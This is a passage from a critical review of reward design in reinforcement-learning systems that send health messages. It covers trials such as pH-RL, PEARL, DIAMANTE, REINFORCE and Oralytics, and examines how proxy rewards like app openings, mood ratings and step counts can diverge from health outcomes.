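A system can also collect mood ratings without trying to improve them. *pH-RL* (el Hassouni, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a general system for choosing messages in health apps and its first test, in MoodBuster, an online platform for treating depression. The researchers wanted people to keep up with the course, so the reward gave equal weight to the fraction of messages received so far that day and the number of mood ratings the person had entered. "Received" probably means that the person had read the message.

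A rating of 1, the lowest mood, therefore earned the same reward as a rating of 7, which made the reward closer to a measure of app use than of mood. The system used the day's highest, lowest and median ratings only to choose the next message.

The system could send an encouraging, informing or affirming message, or none. One of the informing messages reminded people to rate their mood three times a day, which could increase the reward directly even if they never opened a lesson. Other informing messages encouraged people to schedule pleasant activities, which is part of the treatment, but the reward did not count those activities.

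The first test involved 27 students, colleagues and friends of the researchers, who were not selected for depression. They received random messages for one week, then messages chosen by the learned policy for two weeks. El Hassouni and colleagues conclude that the system increased adherence, but the average reward fell. In the evenings, for example, it fell from 1.20 in the first week to 1.00 in the second and 0.93 in the third.

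The averages for the later weeks exceed the first week's only when the researchers exclude people who had become inactive. The evening averages then rise to 1.46 and 1.40. The first week's average apparently still includes those people, so the comparison has a similar flaw to the 2023 mDiabetes analysis, which compared keen responders with everyone else. The fall in reward is not good evidence against the system either, because the researchers had told some participants to stop after the first week. The test had no control group, so the researchers could not establish whether the learned policy made any difference.

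*Improving adherence to an online intervention for low mood* (Amarti, Ciharova and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised pilot trial that used pH-RL. The researchers assigned 106 adults who wanted to improve their mood to a four-week online course with pH-RL messages, a virtual coach or no added support. They analysed data from the 92 who started the course.

| Average result | pH-RL messages | No added support |
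|---|---|---|
| Course pages visited | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Mood ratings entered | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Motivation for the course (0 to 80), start and end | 32.6, 30.6 | 32.4, 30.4 |
| Depression score (0 to 21), start and end | 6.5, 5.9 | 6.8, 5.7 |

None of the differences between these groups was significant. The messages did not detectably increase the number of mood ratings, even though pH-RL used that number to judge which messages worked.

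One participant entered 386 mood ratings, although the app asked for only 84. The published averages and standard deviations are possible only if this person was in the pH-RL group. Without this participant, the group's average would fall from 51 ratings to about 40. The difference from the group without support would then be about 12 ratings, which could still be due to chance.

If the pilot used the original reward formula with no upper limit, this participant's 14 ratings a day would have produced a high reward, whatever their mood. Entering ratings that often is not good evidence of recovery and might even be a sign of worry. Another participant, who did not finish the course, complained that the app's reminders about feeling down made them feel worse. A reward that counts ratings could lead the system to send such a person more reminders.

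The pilot was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants had mild symptoms and were already motivated, so they had limited room to improve. Amarti and colleagues also note that the algorithm needed time to learn and probably began to personalise messages meaningfully only after a week or two.

### Effort on the way to quitting

Effort ratings fall between an opinion of a message and a health outcome. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022), in *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, used them to train a virtual coach for daily smokers who were thinking about quitting or preparing to. In each of five sessions, the coach suggested a small preparatory activity, such as listing and ranking reasons to quit. Half the activities prepared people to become more physically active, because this may make quitting easier.

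The coach could cite experts, mention what other people think, appeal to the person's commitment to quitting, help them to make a plan, or simply suggest the activity. Two to five days later, it asked how much effort they had put in, from 0 to 10. If e is the answer and ē is the average answer in an early session, the reward was

- e/ē − 1 when e is below ē
- 1 − (10 − e)/(10 − ē) when e is above ē
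- 0 when they are equal

If the average is 6, an answer of 3 gives a reward of −0.5 and an answer of 8 gives 0.5. The formula compares each answer with a fixed average instead of the person's previous answer, so the coach gets no extra reward when someone slips back and recovers.

The formula weights effort above and below the average differently. When the average is 6, each point above it adds 0.25 to the reward, but each point below it subtracts only about 0.17. Suppose one message leads everybody to report an effort of 6, while another leads half of them to report 2 and the other half 10. The average effort is 6 in both cases, but the reward is 0 for the first message and about 0.17 for the second, so the formula favours the message that divides people. If the average were below 5, it would favour the message with the more even effect.

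Albers and colleagues chose the persuasion method at random for the first two sessions and trained the algorithm on answers from 516 people. They then compared four versions. The first used the appeal to commitment, the method with the highest average reward. The second also considered the person's current state, such as whether they felt able to do the activity. The third added likely future states, and the fourth added how similar the person was to others in the data.

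The results suggest that these additions helped, especially in later sessions and among people who found the activities useful. But effort was both the algorithm's reward and one of the trial's two main outcomes, alongside a rating of how much the sessions had motivated people. The experiment tested whether a more elaborate algorithm was better at increasing its own reward. It was not designed to test whether greater effort helps people quit, and quitting is not among the outcomes the researchers describe.

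The researchers wanted people to do the activities thoroughly, but effort may be a poor measure of that, even if people report it accurately. Someone who finds it easy to list reasons for quitting may do it thoroughly with little effort, while someone else may struggle for an hour and leave the list half finished. A coach rewarded for effort could come to favour messages that make an activity feel harder.

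The conversation could also have influenced the answers. The coach complimented people who reported a lot of effort and expressed sympathy to those who reported little, which may have encouraged higher ratings later. That would probably have affected all four versions alike. The appeal to commitment is a greater concern, because the coach asked people to explain how the activity fitted their decision to quit, and this might have made it harder for them to admit afterwards that they had made little effort. If so, the algorithm would have overestimated how well this method worked. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and the researchers removed one reason to exaggerate by telling participants that their payment did not depend on their answers.

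### Whether higher ratings led to better outcomes

None of these studies has shown that messages that raise ratings also improve health. The StayWell trial and the pH-RL pilot compared health outcomes between groups but, as with mDiabetes, a null result is weak evidence about the reward unless the algorithm increased that reward. The number of ratings did not detectably rise in the pH-RL pilot, so the trial could hardly test whether more ratings lead to less depression.

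Mood ratings in StayWell probably correlate with final depression scores, because people with severe depression tend to report lower moods, but this correlation could exist even if the tips had no effect on depression. A better test would use the random arm, where some people received, by chance, more of the tips that tend to raise the next mood rating. If those people also had larger falls in depression, this would support using mood as a reward. The analyses Arévalo Avalos and colleagues set out for the trial do not include this comparison.

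## Systems rewarded by app use and recorded behaviour

Phones can record when someone opens an app, electronic pill bottles can record when the cap is removed, and wristbands can count steps. A reward computed from these records does not depend on what people remember, how they interpret a question or what answer they think a health worker wants. The system also receives it when people are too busy to reply. But someone can open an app without eating less salt, and a few hundred extra steps may not lower their blood sugar.

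### Opening an app at a restaurant

LowSalt4Life 2, the trial for people with high blood pressure, rewarded its algorithm when a participant opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving at a shop or restaurant. Opening the app was a proxy for choosing low-salt food, which Gonzalez and colleagues could not measure with a sensor and decided not to ask people about. The 30-minute limit was a compromise between missing people who took a while to look up low-salt food and counting app openings that had nothing to do with the visit.

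The phone detected each arrival by GPS. For the first two months, the app sent a notification with a probability of 80%. The algorithm then used the results to estimate when a notification would lead someone to open the app, based on the time, the weather, what the person seemed to be doing and whether they had opened the app in the past week.

The phone accurately records when a participant opens the app, but opening the app doesn't always coincide with making a low-salt choice. One participant might open the app to clear the notification and then order a salty pizza, which gives a reward of 1. Another might read the reminder on the lock screen and ask for a dish without the sauce, which gives a reward of 0. The algorithm would learn to send reminders when they lead people to open the app and to withhold them when people act on them without opening it.

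The team expected app openings to become a weaker proxy for low-salt choices as people formed habits. For example, a notification in the first month might raise the chance of an opening from 10% to 40% and the chance of a low-salt choice from 20% to 35%. By the last month, when the participant knows what to order, a notification might still raise the chance of a low-salt choice from 70% to 80%, but the chance of an opening would be 5% with or without it. Sending the notification would then no longer increase the algorithm's expected reward, even though it still improved the participant's choices.

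The trial's design allows a test of the reward. Half the participants have the app alone and half also receive notifications. After two months, the researchers randomly divide the notification group, so that some keep the original notifications and others receive notifications timed by the algorithm. If the group with algorithm-timed notifications opened the app more often than the other but ate just as much salt, app opening would look like a poor proxy. But each of these two groups has only about a quarter of the participants, so the trial could miss a modest difference in salt intake. Gonzalez and colleagues plan to examine after the trial whether the reward was suitable.

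### An AI coach that matched human coaches

App use could still be a good reward if using a health app more makes people healthier. The year-long diabetes-prevention trial does not clearly support this, because people with an AI coach were more active than people with human coaches but no more likely to lower their HbA1c.

In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 183 adults with prediabetes to an app called Sweetch and 185 to remote human coaching. Participants met the main target if they kept their HbA1c below 6.5%, the threshold for diabetes, and either lost at least 5% of their weight, lost at least 4% and were active for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c by at least 0.2 percentage points.

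Fifty-eight people (31.7%) in the app group and 59 (31.9%) in the coaching group reached the target. The researchers had decided in advance to count the app as no worse than coaching if the data ruled out a shortfall of 15 percentage points. The lower confidence limit was a shortfall of 8.2 points, so the app met this criterion.

The algorithm's objective is harder to establish. According to an extract in the Timmerman Report, the trial paper describes a reinforcement learning algorithm that did not use a large language model. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024), the trial's protocol, states that the algorithm checked whether a message "leads to action". *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) states that it assigned rewards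 or penalties based on user behaviour. An action could be a walk, a weigh-in or opening the app, and Sweetch collected data on all of these. The trial is therefore not evidence that rewarding app use improves health.

Even if the reward were known, the result would show little about the algorithm because, as the review *Artificial intelligence in obesity management* points out, the trial compared complete programmes. Sweetch's learning algorithm personalised the notifications, but the programme also included a wireless scale, progress graphs and lessons. At the end, participants most often rated the scale, weight tracking and activity tracking as helpful.

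More people also started the app programme (171 of 183) than the coaching programme (153 of 185). The similar success rates therefore show that referral to either programme worked about equally well, but the app may have been less effective than coaching among people who started. The trial also had no group without a programme. Some people might have reached the target anyway, because a fall of 0.2 points in HbA1c can result from ordinary variation between tests.

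Lalani and colleagues found that people who used the app more had better results. Over 11 months, 151 people in the app group opened it on a median of 98 days. The odds of reaching the main target were 2.6 times as high in the third who used the app most as in the third who used it least (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 6.0). Research staff measured weight and HbA1c at study visits, and separate wrist monitors measured activity, so errors in the app's data could not have created this link.

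It is less clear whether using the app causes weight loss. Someone who is losing weight may enjoy opening the app to look at the graph, and a motivated person may both use the app and eat less. An algorithm that used more intriguing notifications to get people to open the app might therefore have no effect on their weight. Lalani and colleagues devised this analysis after the trial and present it as a source of hypotheses.

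### Pill bottles in a diabetes trial

Recorded behaviour can be more closely related to health than app use is. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes the REINFORCE trial, in which the reward was the fraction of the previous day's doses that a patient appeared to have taken. If a patient took every dose of one medicine and half the doses of another, the reward was 0.75.

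The trial included 60 people with type 2 diabetes and an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. All kept their diabetes tablets in bottles whose caps recorded each opening. For six months, 29 patients received a daily text from a contextual bandit, while the other 31 received only an introductory text and occasional reminders to connect the bottles to their phones. The bandit chose features of each text, such as whether it described the benefits of taking medicine or the harm of skipping it, and whether it told patients on how many days in the past week they had taken their medicine.

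Average adherence was 74.3% in the text group and 67.7% in the control group, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. Adjusting for initial differences between the groups roughly doubled the estimate to 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). Adjustment is reasonable in a small trial, where chance can easily leave the groups unequal, but here the conclusion depends on it, because a rough interval for the unadjusted difference runs from −9 to 22 points, which includes zero.

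The paper uses HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, to select patients and divide them into subgroups, but does not report whether it improved. A trial of this size would probably have missed an improvement. If taking every dose lowers HbA1c by 1 percentage point compared with taking none, taking an extra 13.6% of doses would lower it by about 0.14 points. Patients' HbA1c at the start had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a simple comparison would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

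The trial also could not establish whether learning helped, because it had no group that received ordinary texts. Lauffenburger and colleagues left one out partly to test the largest effect the system might have. They do report signs of learning. The message features explained a growing share of the daily variation in adherence, consistently over 40% by the end.

Patients took 90% of their doses on the day after a text about their recent record, compared with 76% to 82% after texts with other features. This difference is hard to interpret because the algorithm chose who received which message. If it sent texts about recent records mainly to reliable patients, the same pattern could appear even if those texts had no effect.

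Bottle openings are also an imperfect measure of pills taken. A patient might open the bottle after a reminder, get distracted and not take the tablet. Openings undercount doses when someone takes out a week's tablets at once to fill a pillbox, though the trial excluded people who wanted to keep using one. Lauffenburger and colleagues cite evidence that openings correlate strongly with consumption, and both groups used the same bottles. However, only one group received daily texts about its medicine. If the texts made people open bottles without taking more tablets, those openings would have been counted as a benefit.

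### Steps recorded by a wristband

PEARL tested a step-count reward on a much larger scale and included the comparisons that REINFORCE lacked. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, randomly assigned 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers to four groups for 60 days. All had reported walking fewer than 8,000 steps a day. One group received no messages. The other three received one short motivational message, or "nudge", a day from the same collection. One of these groups received nudges chosen at random, and another received nudges chosen by fixed rules based on a survey of each person's barriers to exercise. For the third, a contextual bandit chose among six themes and two times of day.

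If y is the number of steps a person took in the 24 hours after a nudge, and y₀ is that person's average before the study for the same kind of day, the reward was

(y − y₀) / y₀

If someone who normally walks 2,000 steps walks 2,500, the reward is 0.25, while an increase from 6,000 to 6,500 gives only 0.08. The formula therefore gives more weight to extra steps by inactive people, which suits a health programme if they have the most to gain. Because y₀ stays fixed throughout the study, the system gets no extra reward when a person's step count falls and then recovers, unlike a system that counts only rises in a score.

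The main outcome was the change in average daily steps from the month before the study to the second month of nudges. Lee and colleagues analysed 7,711 people who met the entry criteria and had worn their Fitbits enough. The intervals below are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Comparison | Difference in daily steps, month 1 | Difference in daily steps, month 2 | One of the planned main tests |
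|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit or no nudges | 296 (140 to 452) | 210 (46 to 374) | No |
| Bandit or random nudges | 218 (64 to 372) | 147 (−15 to 309) | Yes, at month 2 |
| Bandit or fixed rules | 238 (86 to 391) | 135 (−25 to 295) | Yes, at month 2 |
| Random nudges or no nudges | 78 (−79 to 234) | 63 (−102 to 228) | Yes, at month 2 |

The fourth planned test compared the fixed rules with random nudges and found a difference of 12 steps. None of the four tests was statistically significant. In month two, the bandit group walked significantly more than the group without nudges. The paper's abstract presents this comparison as one of the planned main tests, but it was not.

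The month-one advantage over random nudges is still the best evidence among these trials that learning from recorded behaviour can change behaviour, because both groups received the same number of nudges from the same collection. However, the analysis left out 43% of the people who had joined. It kept 59% of the bandit group, 57% of the random group and 55% of the group without nudges, so the groups may have become slightly less comparable.

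The bandit group walked 490 more steps a day in month two than before the study. The control group that received no nudges also walked 289 more, perhaps because they had joined a study about walking or because the weather improved. Without a control group, the researchers might have attributed the whole 490-step increase to the algorithm.

The data do not clearly show that the bandit's advantage over no nudges shrank in the second month. When Lee and colleagues modelled daily steps, the advantage changed by −0.6 steps a day, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.2. They suggest that the reward helps to explain the apparent decline, because it counted steps in the next 24 hours but not whether people stayed interested. They propose a reward that also gives weight to lasting habits. Their explanation is plausible, but if the advantage did shrink, people may simply have got used to the nudges.

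The paper also leaves unclear how often the bandit used what it had learned. It defines ε as the probability of sending a random nudge and sets it at 0.7 or 0.8, which would make most nudges random. But it also states that a lower ε means more exploration, which implies that only 20% to 30% were random. If most nudges were random, the trial may have underestimated the learned policy's value because it used that policy for only a minority of nudges.

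The exit survey is another reason to prefer step counts to opinions. Of 325 respondents who had received no nudges, 159 said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family. Some may have been thinking of the ordinary reminders Fitbit sends all its users.

### Steps recorded by a phone

*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller trial, DIAMANTE, which tested daily texts for 24 weeks in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The final analysis included 168 people. In the adaptive group of 55, a bandit algorithm chose the type and timing of messages to increase the next day's steps. Another 56 people received messages chosen at random, and the 57 in the control group received only a weekly question about their mood.

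In the adaptive group, the daily step count rose by an average of 3.6 steps with each day of the trial (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.78). By the end, people were walking about 606 more steps a day than at the start, an increase of 19%. The daily rise was 3.3 steps smaller in the random group (1.6 to 4.9) and 2.8 smaller in the control group (1.1 to 4.5).

| Group | Daily steps at the start | Change over 168 days | Daily steps at the end | Average days of missing data |
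|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | +606 | 3,803 | 14 |
| Random | 3,698 | +59 | 3,757 | 20 |
| Control | 3,480 | +136 | 3,616 | 26 |

These estimates come from the researchers' statistical model, and they make the result look less impressive. The adaptive group started lowest and finished only about 50 steps above the random group. It walked the least of the three groups on average over the whole trial. The groups may have differed at the start by chance. If the adaptive group began during an unusually inactive period, its steps would have tended to rise anyway.

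The model also allowed each person a different starting level but applied the same trend to everyone in a group. Real trends differ from person to person, and in a group of 55 a few people with large increases can noticeably raise the average. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

The step counts are also a concern because they came from participants' own phones. Aguilera and colleagues gave no instructions about carrying the phones, so that the trial would resemble ordinary use. A phone left on a table misses the steps its owner takes around the house, so someone who starts keeping it in a pocket can add hundreds of steps to the record without walking any more than before.

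The messages may have encouraged people to carry their phones more. A text that gives yesterday's step count reminds people that the phone is counting, and the adaptive group received such texts on about 48% of days, compared with 41% in the random group. The adaptive group also had the fewest days of missing data. This does not prove that people carried their phones more, but the algorithm would learn to favour a message that increased recorded steps, whether it made people walk more or only carry their phones more.

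The adaptive group also received more messages, going without a motivational message on 9% of days, compared with 24% in the random group. Part of the algorithm's benefit may therefore have come from sending messages more often rather than from finding the right message for each person. The paper reports no results for blood sugar or changes in depression.

### Walks that replace other walks

Even an accurate step count can overstate a prompt's effect if it covers too short a time. Someone who walks at lunchtime because of a prompt may skip the walk they would otherwise have taken after dinner. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Walton, Collins and colleagues, 2020), a draft guide to trial design, calls this compensatory behaviour and lists it among the reasons a message can improve a proximal outcome without improving the distal one. Others are that the designers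 misunderstood how the two outcomes are linked, or that the short-term effect is too weak.

One of the guide's examples is HeartSteps, a six-week study of an activity app. Participants chose five times of day, and at each one the app sent or withheld a prompt at random. The researchers measured the prompts' effect by counting steps in the 30 minutes after each of these times. They thought 15 minutes would give people too little time to respond and an hour would include too much unrelated movement. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the protocol for a later trial, reports that prompts to walk raised the step count by 24%, although the effect did not persist consistently. A 30-minute count cannot show whether people then moved less in the evening.

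A reward based on steps in the next 30 minutes could lead an algorithm to choose the wrong message. Suppose a lunchtime prompt adds 500 steps straight away but leads people to take 400 fewer in the evening. Another message suggests getting off the bus one stop early on the way home, which adds 300 steps in the evening without replacing other walking. The 30-minute reward would be 500 for the first message and zero for the second, although the second adds three times as many steps over the day. PEARL's 24-hour reward would rank these messages correctly but would still miss compensation on later days, such as extra rest after a long walk.

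A longer period also makes learning slower, because it includes more movement unrelated to the message. Suppose a message adds 100 steps without reducing steps at other times. If half-hour counts have a standard deviation of 400 steps, a researcher would need about 250 occasions with the message and 250 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If daily counts have a standard deviation of 2,500, each number rises to about 9,800. The adaptive group in DIAMANTE produced at most 9,240 days of data in total, spread across dozens of combinations of messages and times.

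People can also compensate in what they eat. A LowSalt4Life 2 participant who chooses a low-salt lunch might feel free to have a saltier dinner at home, where the algorithm does not measure responses.

### Gains that are too small or too brief

In PEARL's second month, the bandit group walked 210 more steps a day than the group without nudges. At 100 steps a minute, that is about two minutes of walking a day, or 15 minutes a week. For someone of the trial's average weight, 91 kg, the extra walking would burn very roughly 10 kilocalories a day. Over 60 days, with no change in eating, they would lose less than 0.1 kg of body fat.

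An average increase of 210 steps a day could come from one person in ten walking 2,100 more steps while nobody else changed, and those few people might benefit noticeably. Lee and colleagues argue that even an extra 200 to 300 steps a day could matter across a large population, particularly among inactive people, if the increase lasts and includes some vigorous activity. They cite studies that link higher step counts with lower risks of disease and death. But illness also makes people walk less, so those studies may overstate the benefit of a few hundred extra steps.

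A message that adds more steps per day may add fewer overall if its effect fades sooner. Suppose one message adds 2,000 steps a day for two weeks before people tire of it, while another adds 300 steps a day for six months. The first adds 28,000 steps in total and the second about 55,000. A contextual bandit would initially favour the first, because its daily reward is higher and the algorithm does not account for people later losing interest. Because HbA1c mainly reflects blood glucose over the previous two or three months, a test at six months would show almost no effect from the extra walking in the first two weeks.

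Lauffenburger and colleagues cite a trial that compared three approaches in 27 people with type 2 diabetes. Those who received texts chosen by reinforcement learning became more active and had lower HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, than those who received unpersonalised weekly texts. This is more direct evidence for an activity reward than PEARL or DIAMANTE provides. But with so few people, a change of medicine or diet in one or two of them could account for much of the difference in HbA1c.

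## Designing a reward that stays closer to health

PEARL's reward covered only the 24 hours after each nudge, so it could not capture any loss of interest weeks later. Designers can subtract an estimate of such later effects from the reward, or combine several signals so that the reward does not depend on just one. They can also limit how far the system optimises any reward.

### Oralytics and the cost of one more prompt

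Oralytics is an American app for people at risk of dental disease. It works with an electric toothbrush that records how long people brush and when they press too hard. Twice a day, shortly before the person's usual brushing time, a contextual bandit decides whether to send a prompt, such as feedback on recent brushing or the chance of a small gift.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, began with the behaviour they wanted to improve. They defined brushing quality as

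Q = min(B − P, 180)

Here B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P the number spent pressing too hard. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds. The limit of 180 means the system gains nothing by getting people to brush for longer than that.

The researchers assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing session worse, so a bandit rewarded with Q alone would have little reason to hold one back. But people who get too many prompts may become annoyed or stop noticing them, which makes later prompts less effective. Multi-step learning could in principle estimate this loss, but the team expected too little data for that. Instead they subtracted a cost from the reward:

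R = Q − C

The cost C is zero when the app sends no prompt. When it sends one,

C = ξ₁·[B̄ > 111]·[Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂·[Ā > 0.8]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of the week's 14 opportunities at which the app sent a prompt. Both averages give recent sessions more weight. The penalties ξ₁ and ξ₂ are in seconds of brushing. A prompt to someone who already brushes well reduces the reward by ξ₁ if they have recently had prompts at more than about half of the opportunities. A prompt to anyone reduces it by ξ₂ if they have had prompts at more than about 80% of them.

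In the language of multi-step learning, C is a rough substitute for

E[ V(s′) | no prompt ] − E[ V(s′) | prompt ]

where V(s′) is the total reward the system can still earn from the next state. An ordinary bandit treats this difference as zero.

### How the team chose the penalties

The team built simulated users from the toothbrush records of 13 people who had received no messages, then added assumed effects of prompts. Whenever a simulated person met either condition in the cost formula, later prompts kept only 80%, 50% or none of their effect for at least a week. For each combination of penalties between 0 and 180 seconds, the team simulated 100 trials with 72 people each.

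Average brushing quality was lowest without a penalty in every version. When over-prompted people stopped responding altogether, it was roughly 84 seconds without a penalty and 96 with the best one. When prompts kept 80% of their effect, the figures were roughly 99 and 105. The best penalties varied between versions, and in the mildest version the best value of ξ₁ was zero. The team planned to use 100 seconds for both penalties as a compromise.

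The simulated users tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds in the penalty formula, so the simulation shows only that the penalty helps if people behave as the team expected. Real people might tire sooner or not at all.

A penalty of 100 seconds is also very large. If a prompt adds 15 seconds of brushing, its net reward is 15 below the thresholds and −85 once one of them applies, so the penalty is close to a ban on prompting. The algorithm predicts rewards with a linear formula, so it cannot reproduce this sudden drop exactly. Some of the penalty may therefore discourage prompts to people still below the thresholds.

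Trella and colleagues judged every version by brushing quality Q and used the penalised reward R only for learning. Judging by R could mislead, because a system can increase R just by sending fewer prompts. For example, a policy that sends prompts might produce an average quality of 80 seconds with an average penalty of 10, so that R is 70. A policy that never sends prompts might produce a quality of 75 with no penalty, so that R is 75. The second policy has the higher R, although people brush less well under it. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) confirms that the main analysis of the later trial also uses brushing quality.

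### What the Oralytics trial found

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each for 70 days. Everyone received the app, and the algorithm randomised whether to send a prompt at each decision point. Researchers can therefore compare occasions with and without a prompt, but they cannot compare Oralytics with ordinary care.

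Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether the algorithm in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* had learned anything from the 72 people with usable data. For each of 16 situations, they reran the algorithm in simulated trials where prompts made no difference in that situation, and checked whether the real estimates stood out from the simulated ones.

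The algorithm had learned that prompts help in the evening when a person had recently averaged about 28 seconds of good brushing, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that they do not help in the morning when a person had averaged about 100 seconds, had received prompts almost half the time and had opened the app. Prompts also appeared to help poor brushers in the morning, but the simulations in which prompts had no effect produced much the same pattern.

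These findings fit the idea that prompts work best for people who brush poorly and have received few prompts. However, the algorithm estimated the effect of prompts on the penalised reward, so the penalty could partly explain why prompts did not appear to help good brushers. The paper leaves the main analysis of whether prompts improved brushing for later. The trial also did not test a version without the cost term, so the evidence for including that term still comes from the simulations.

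The cost term also could not fix the timing of the trial's prompts, which the app based on the brushing times that participants gave at the start and never updated. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. If half of all prompts come too late, a prompt that adds 10 seconds of brushing when it is on time will appear to add only 5 on average, which makes its effect harder to learn.

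A follow-up randomised trial adjusts the timing to each person's recent habits. Tundra Space's copy of its registration lists 230 participants, only some of whom receive the coaching, and a completion date of September 2027.

Even a perfect measure of brushing is only a proxy for healthy teeth. Contemporary Pediatrics (2025) describes a trial of text messages to parents about their children's teeth. The messages improved some habits, including the use of fluoride toothpaste, but had no effect on the children's tooth decay.

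### Combining several signals

A reward can also combine several measurements. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the HeartSteps reward could draw on step counts, feelings about physical activity or use of the app. Combining signals helps most when they have different weaknesses. For example, a message's wording may inflate questionnaire answers, but it cannot directly change a motion sensor's reading.

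In the opening example of Goodhart's law, message A added 20 minutes a week to both actual and reported exercise, while message B added 5 and 30. If a sensor measures the actual change correctly, the result of combining it with the reports depends on the weights:

| Weight on report | Weight on sensor | Reward for A | Reward for B | Preferred message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 17.5 | A |
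| 80% | 20% | 20 | 25 | B |

The preference changes when the report has a weight of 60%. Real sensors miss swimming and some farm work, so the designers can't simply drop the questionnaire. They have to decide how far to trust each source, often without knowing how much a message inflates the questionnaire answers.

The units matter too. If a designer adds raw step counts to a mood rating from 1 to 9, the step count will almost entirely determine the reward. None of the trials described so far compared a combined reward with a simpler one, so there is little evidence on which weights work in practice.

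### Rewards built from intermediate causes

When a distal outcome takes too long to measure, designers can reward the steps that lead to it. They might measure activity and app use, estimate how much each contributes to that outcome, and weight them accordingly in the reward.

In *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times*, Gao, Lai and colleagues (2024) show how intermediate causes can help a system learn without being part of the reward. They designed an algorithm for a future version of HeartSteps, which decides five times a day whether to send a prompt. The reward is a daily survey measure of how committed the person is to being active. All five decisions can affect it, so they treat each day as a "bag" of decisions with a single reward.

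In their causal diagram, a prompt can increase commitment by getting the person to walk in the next 30 minutes. It can also reduce commitment, because people who get too many notifications stop using the app. The algorithm's state includes step counts and app use, so by the afternoon it can account for how people responded to the morning's prompts.

Gao and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations based on 42 HeartSteps users, comparing it with alternatives that included a bandit rewarded for steps in the 30 minutes after each decision. The new algorithm earned more of the daily reward in every version of the simulation except one, where prompts were so beneficial that sending them nearly all the time was best. Its advantage was greatest when prompts did more to drive people away from the app. These results support looking beyond immediate steps, but they come only from simulations,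 and the daily reward was self-reported.

Because the algorithm still learned from the daily reward, it also did well when the causal diagram was wrong, for example when prompts affected commitment by an unmeasured route. A reward made only of intermediate causes would lack this correction, so it needs the assumption that messages affect the distal outcome only through the measured steps. To estimate the weights, researchers must also measure anything that influences both those steps and the outcome. Good weather, for instance, could make people walk more and feel more committed, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of walking.

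*Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) presents a method for estimating such links and applies it to the first HeartSteps study, using step counts after each decision in the first five weeks and an outcome from the sixth. The study had only 37 participants, so such estimates are likely to be imprecise.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang proposed a related tool, the *surrogate index*. It combines several short-term measures into a prediction of a long-term outcome:

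index = E[ Y | S₁, …, Sₖ, X ]

For a diabetes programme, Y might be a person's risk of diabetes in five years, the S terms might be their activity, weight and blood sugar after three months, and X might be their age and other characteristics. Researchers estimate the formula from an older dataset that includes the long-term outcome, then apply it to people in a new study.

The index depends on two main assumptions. The programme must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, and those measures must predict the outcome in the new study as they did in the old data. Athey and her co-authors designed the index to evaluate programmes. Using it as a reward makes both assumptions harder to satisfy, because the system searches for messages that raise the index. If reported exercise is one of the measures, the system would reward message B for 30 minutes of exercise, most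 of which did not happen.

### Limits on optimisation

Designers can also restrict the policy itself, most simply by capping the number of messages. Oralytics had automatic checks that alerted staff if the algorithm selected more prompts than a set maximum or fewer than a set minimum. A cap protects people from overload even if the cost term is wrong, but it does not stop the system from choosing misleading messages within the limit.

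Another restriction is a minimum probability for each option. Oralytics kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1, mainly so that researchers could estimate the prompts' effects afterwards. Such limits also reduce the harm from a bad reward. Suppose message A adds 20 minutes of actual exercise and message B adds 5. If a system wrongly prefers B but must send A 20% of the time, the average gain is 8 minutes instead of 5. If it correctly prefers A, having to send B 20% of the time lowers the average gain from 20 minutes to 17. Oralytics used these limits with real patients but did not compare results with and without them.

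A third approach starts from a policy that the designers already trust and penalises the system for moving away from it. *Correlated Proxies* recommends maximising

J(π) − σ·√(1 − r²)·√D

Here J(π) is the average proxy reward, σ is its standard deviation under the trusted policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. D measures how far the new policy π has moved from the trusted policy π₀. For a bandit that sends everyone the same mix of messages,

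D = Σₐ π(a)² / π₀(a) − 1

The paper proves that if the proxy reward rises by more than the penalty, the true reward also improves. The proof requires r to be positive and the trusted policy to have some chance of taking every action that the new policy takes.

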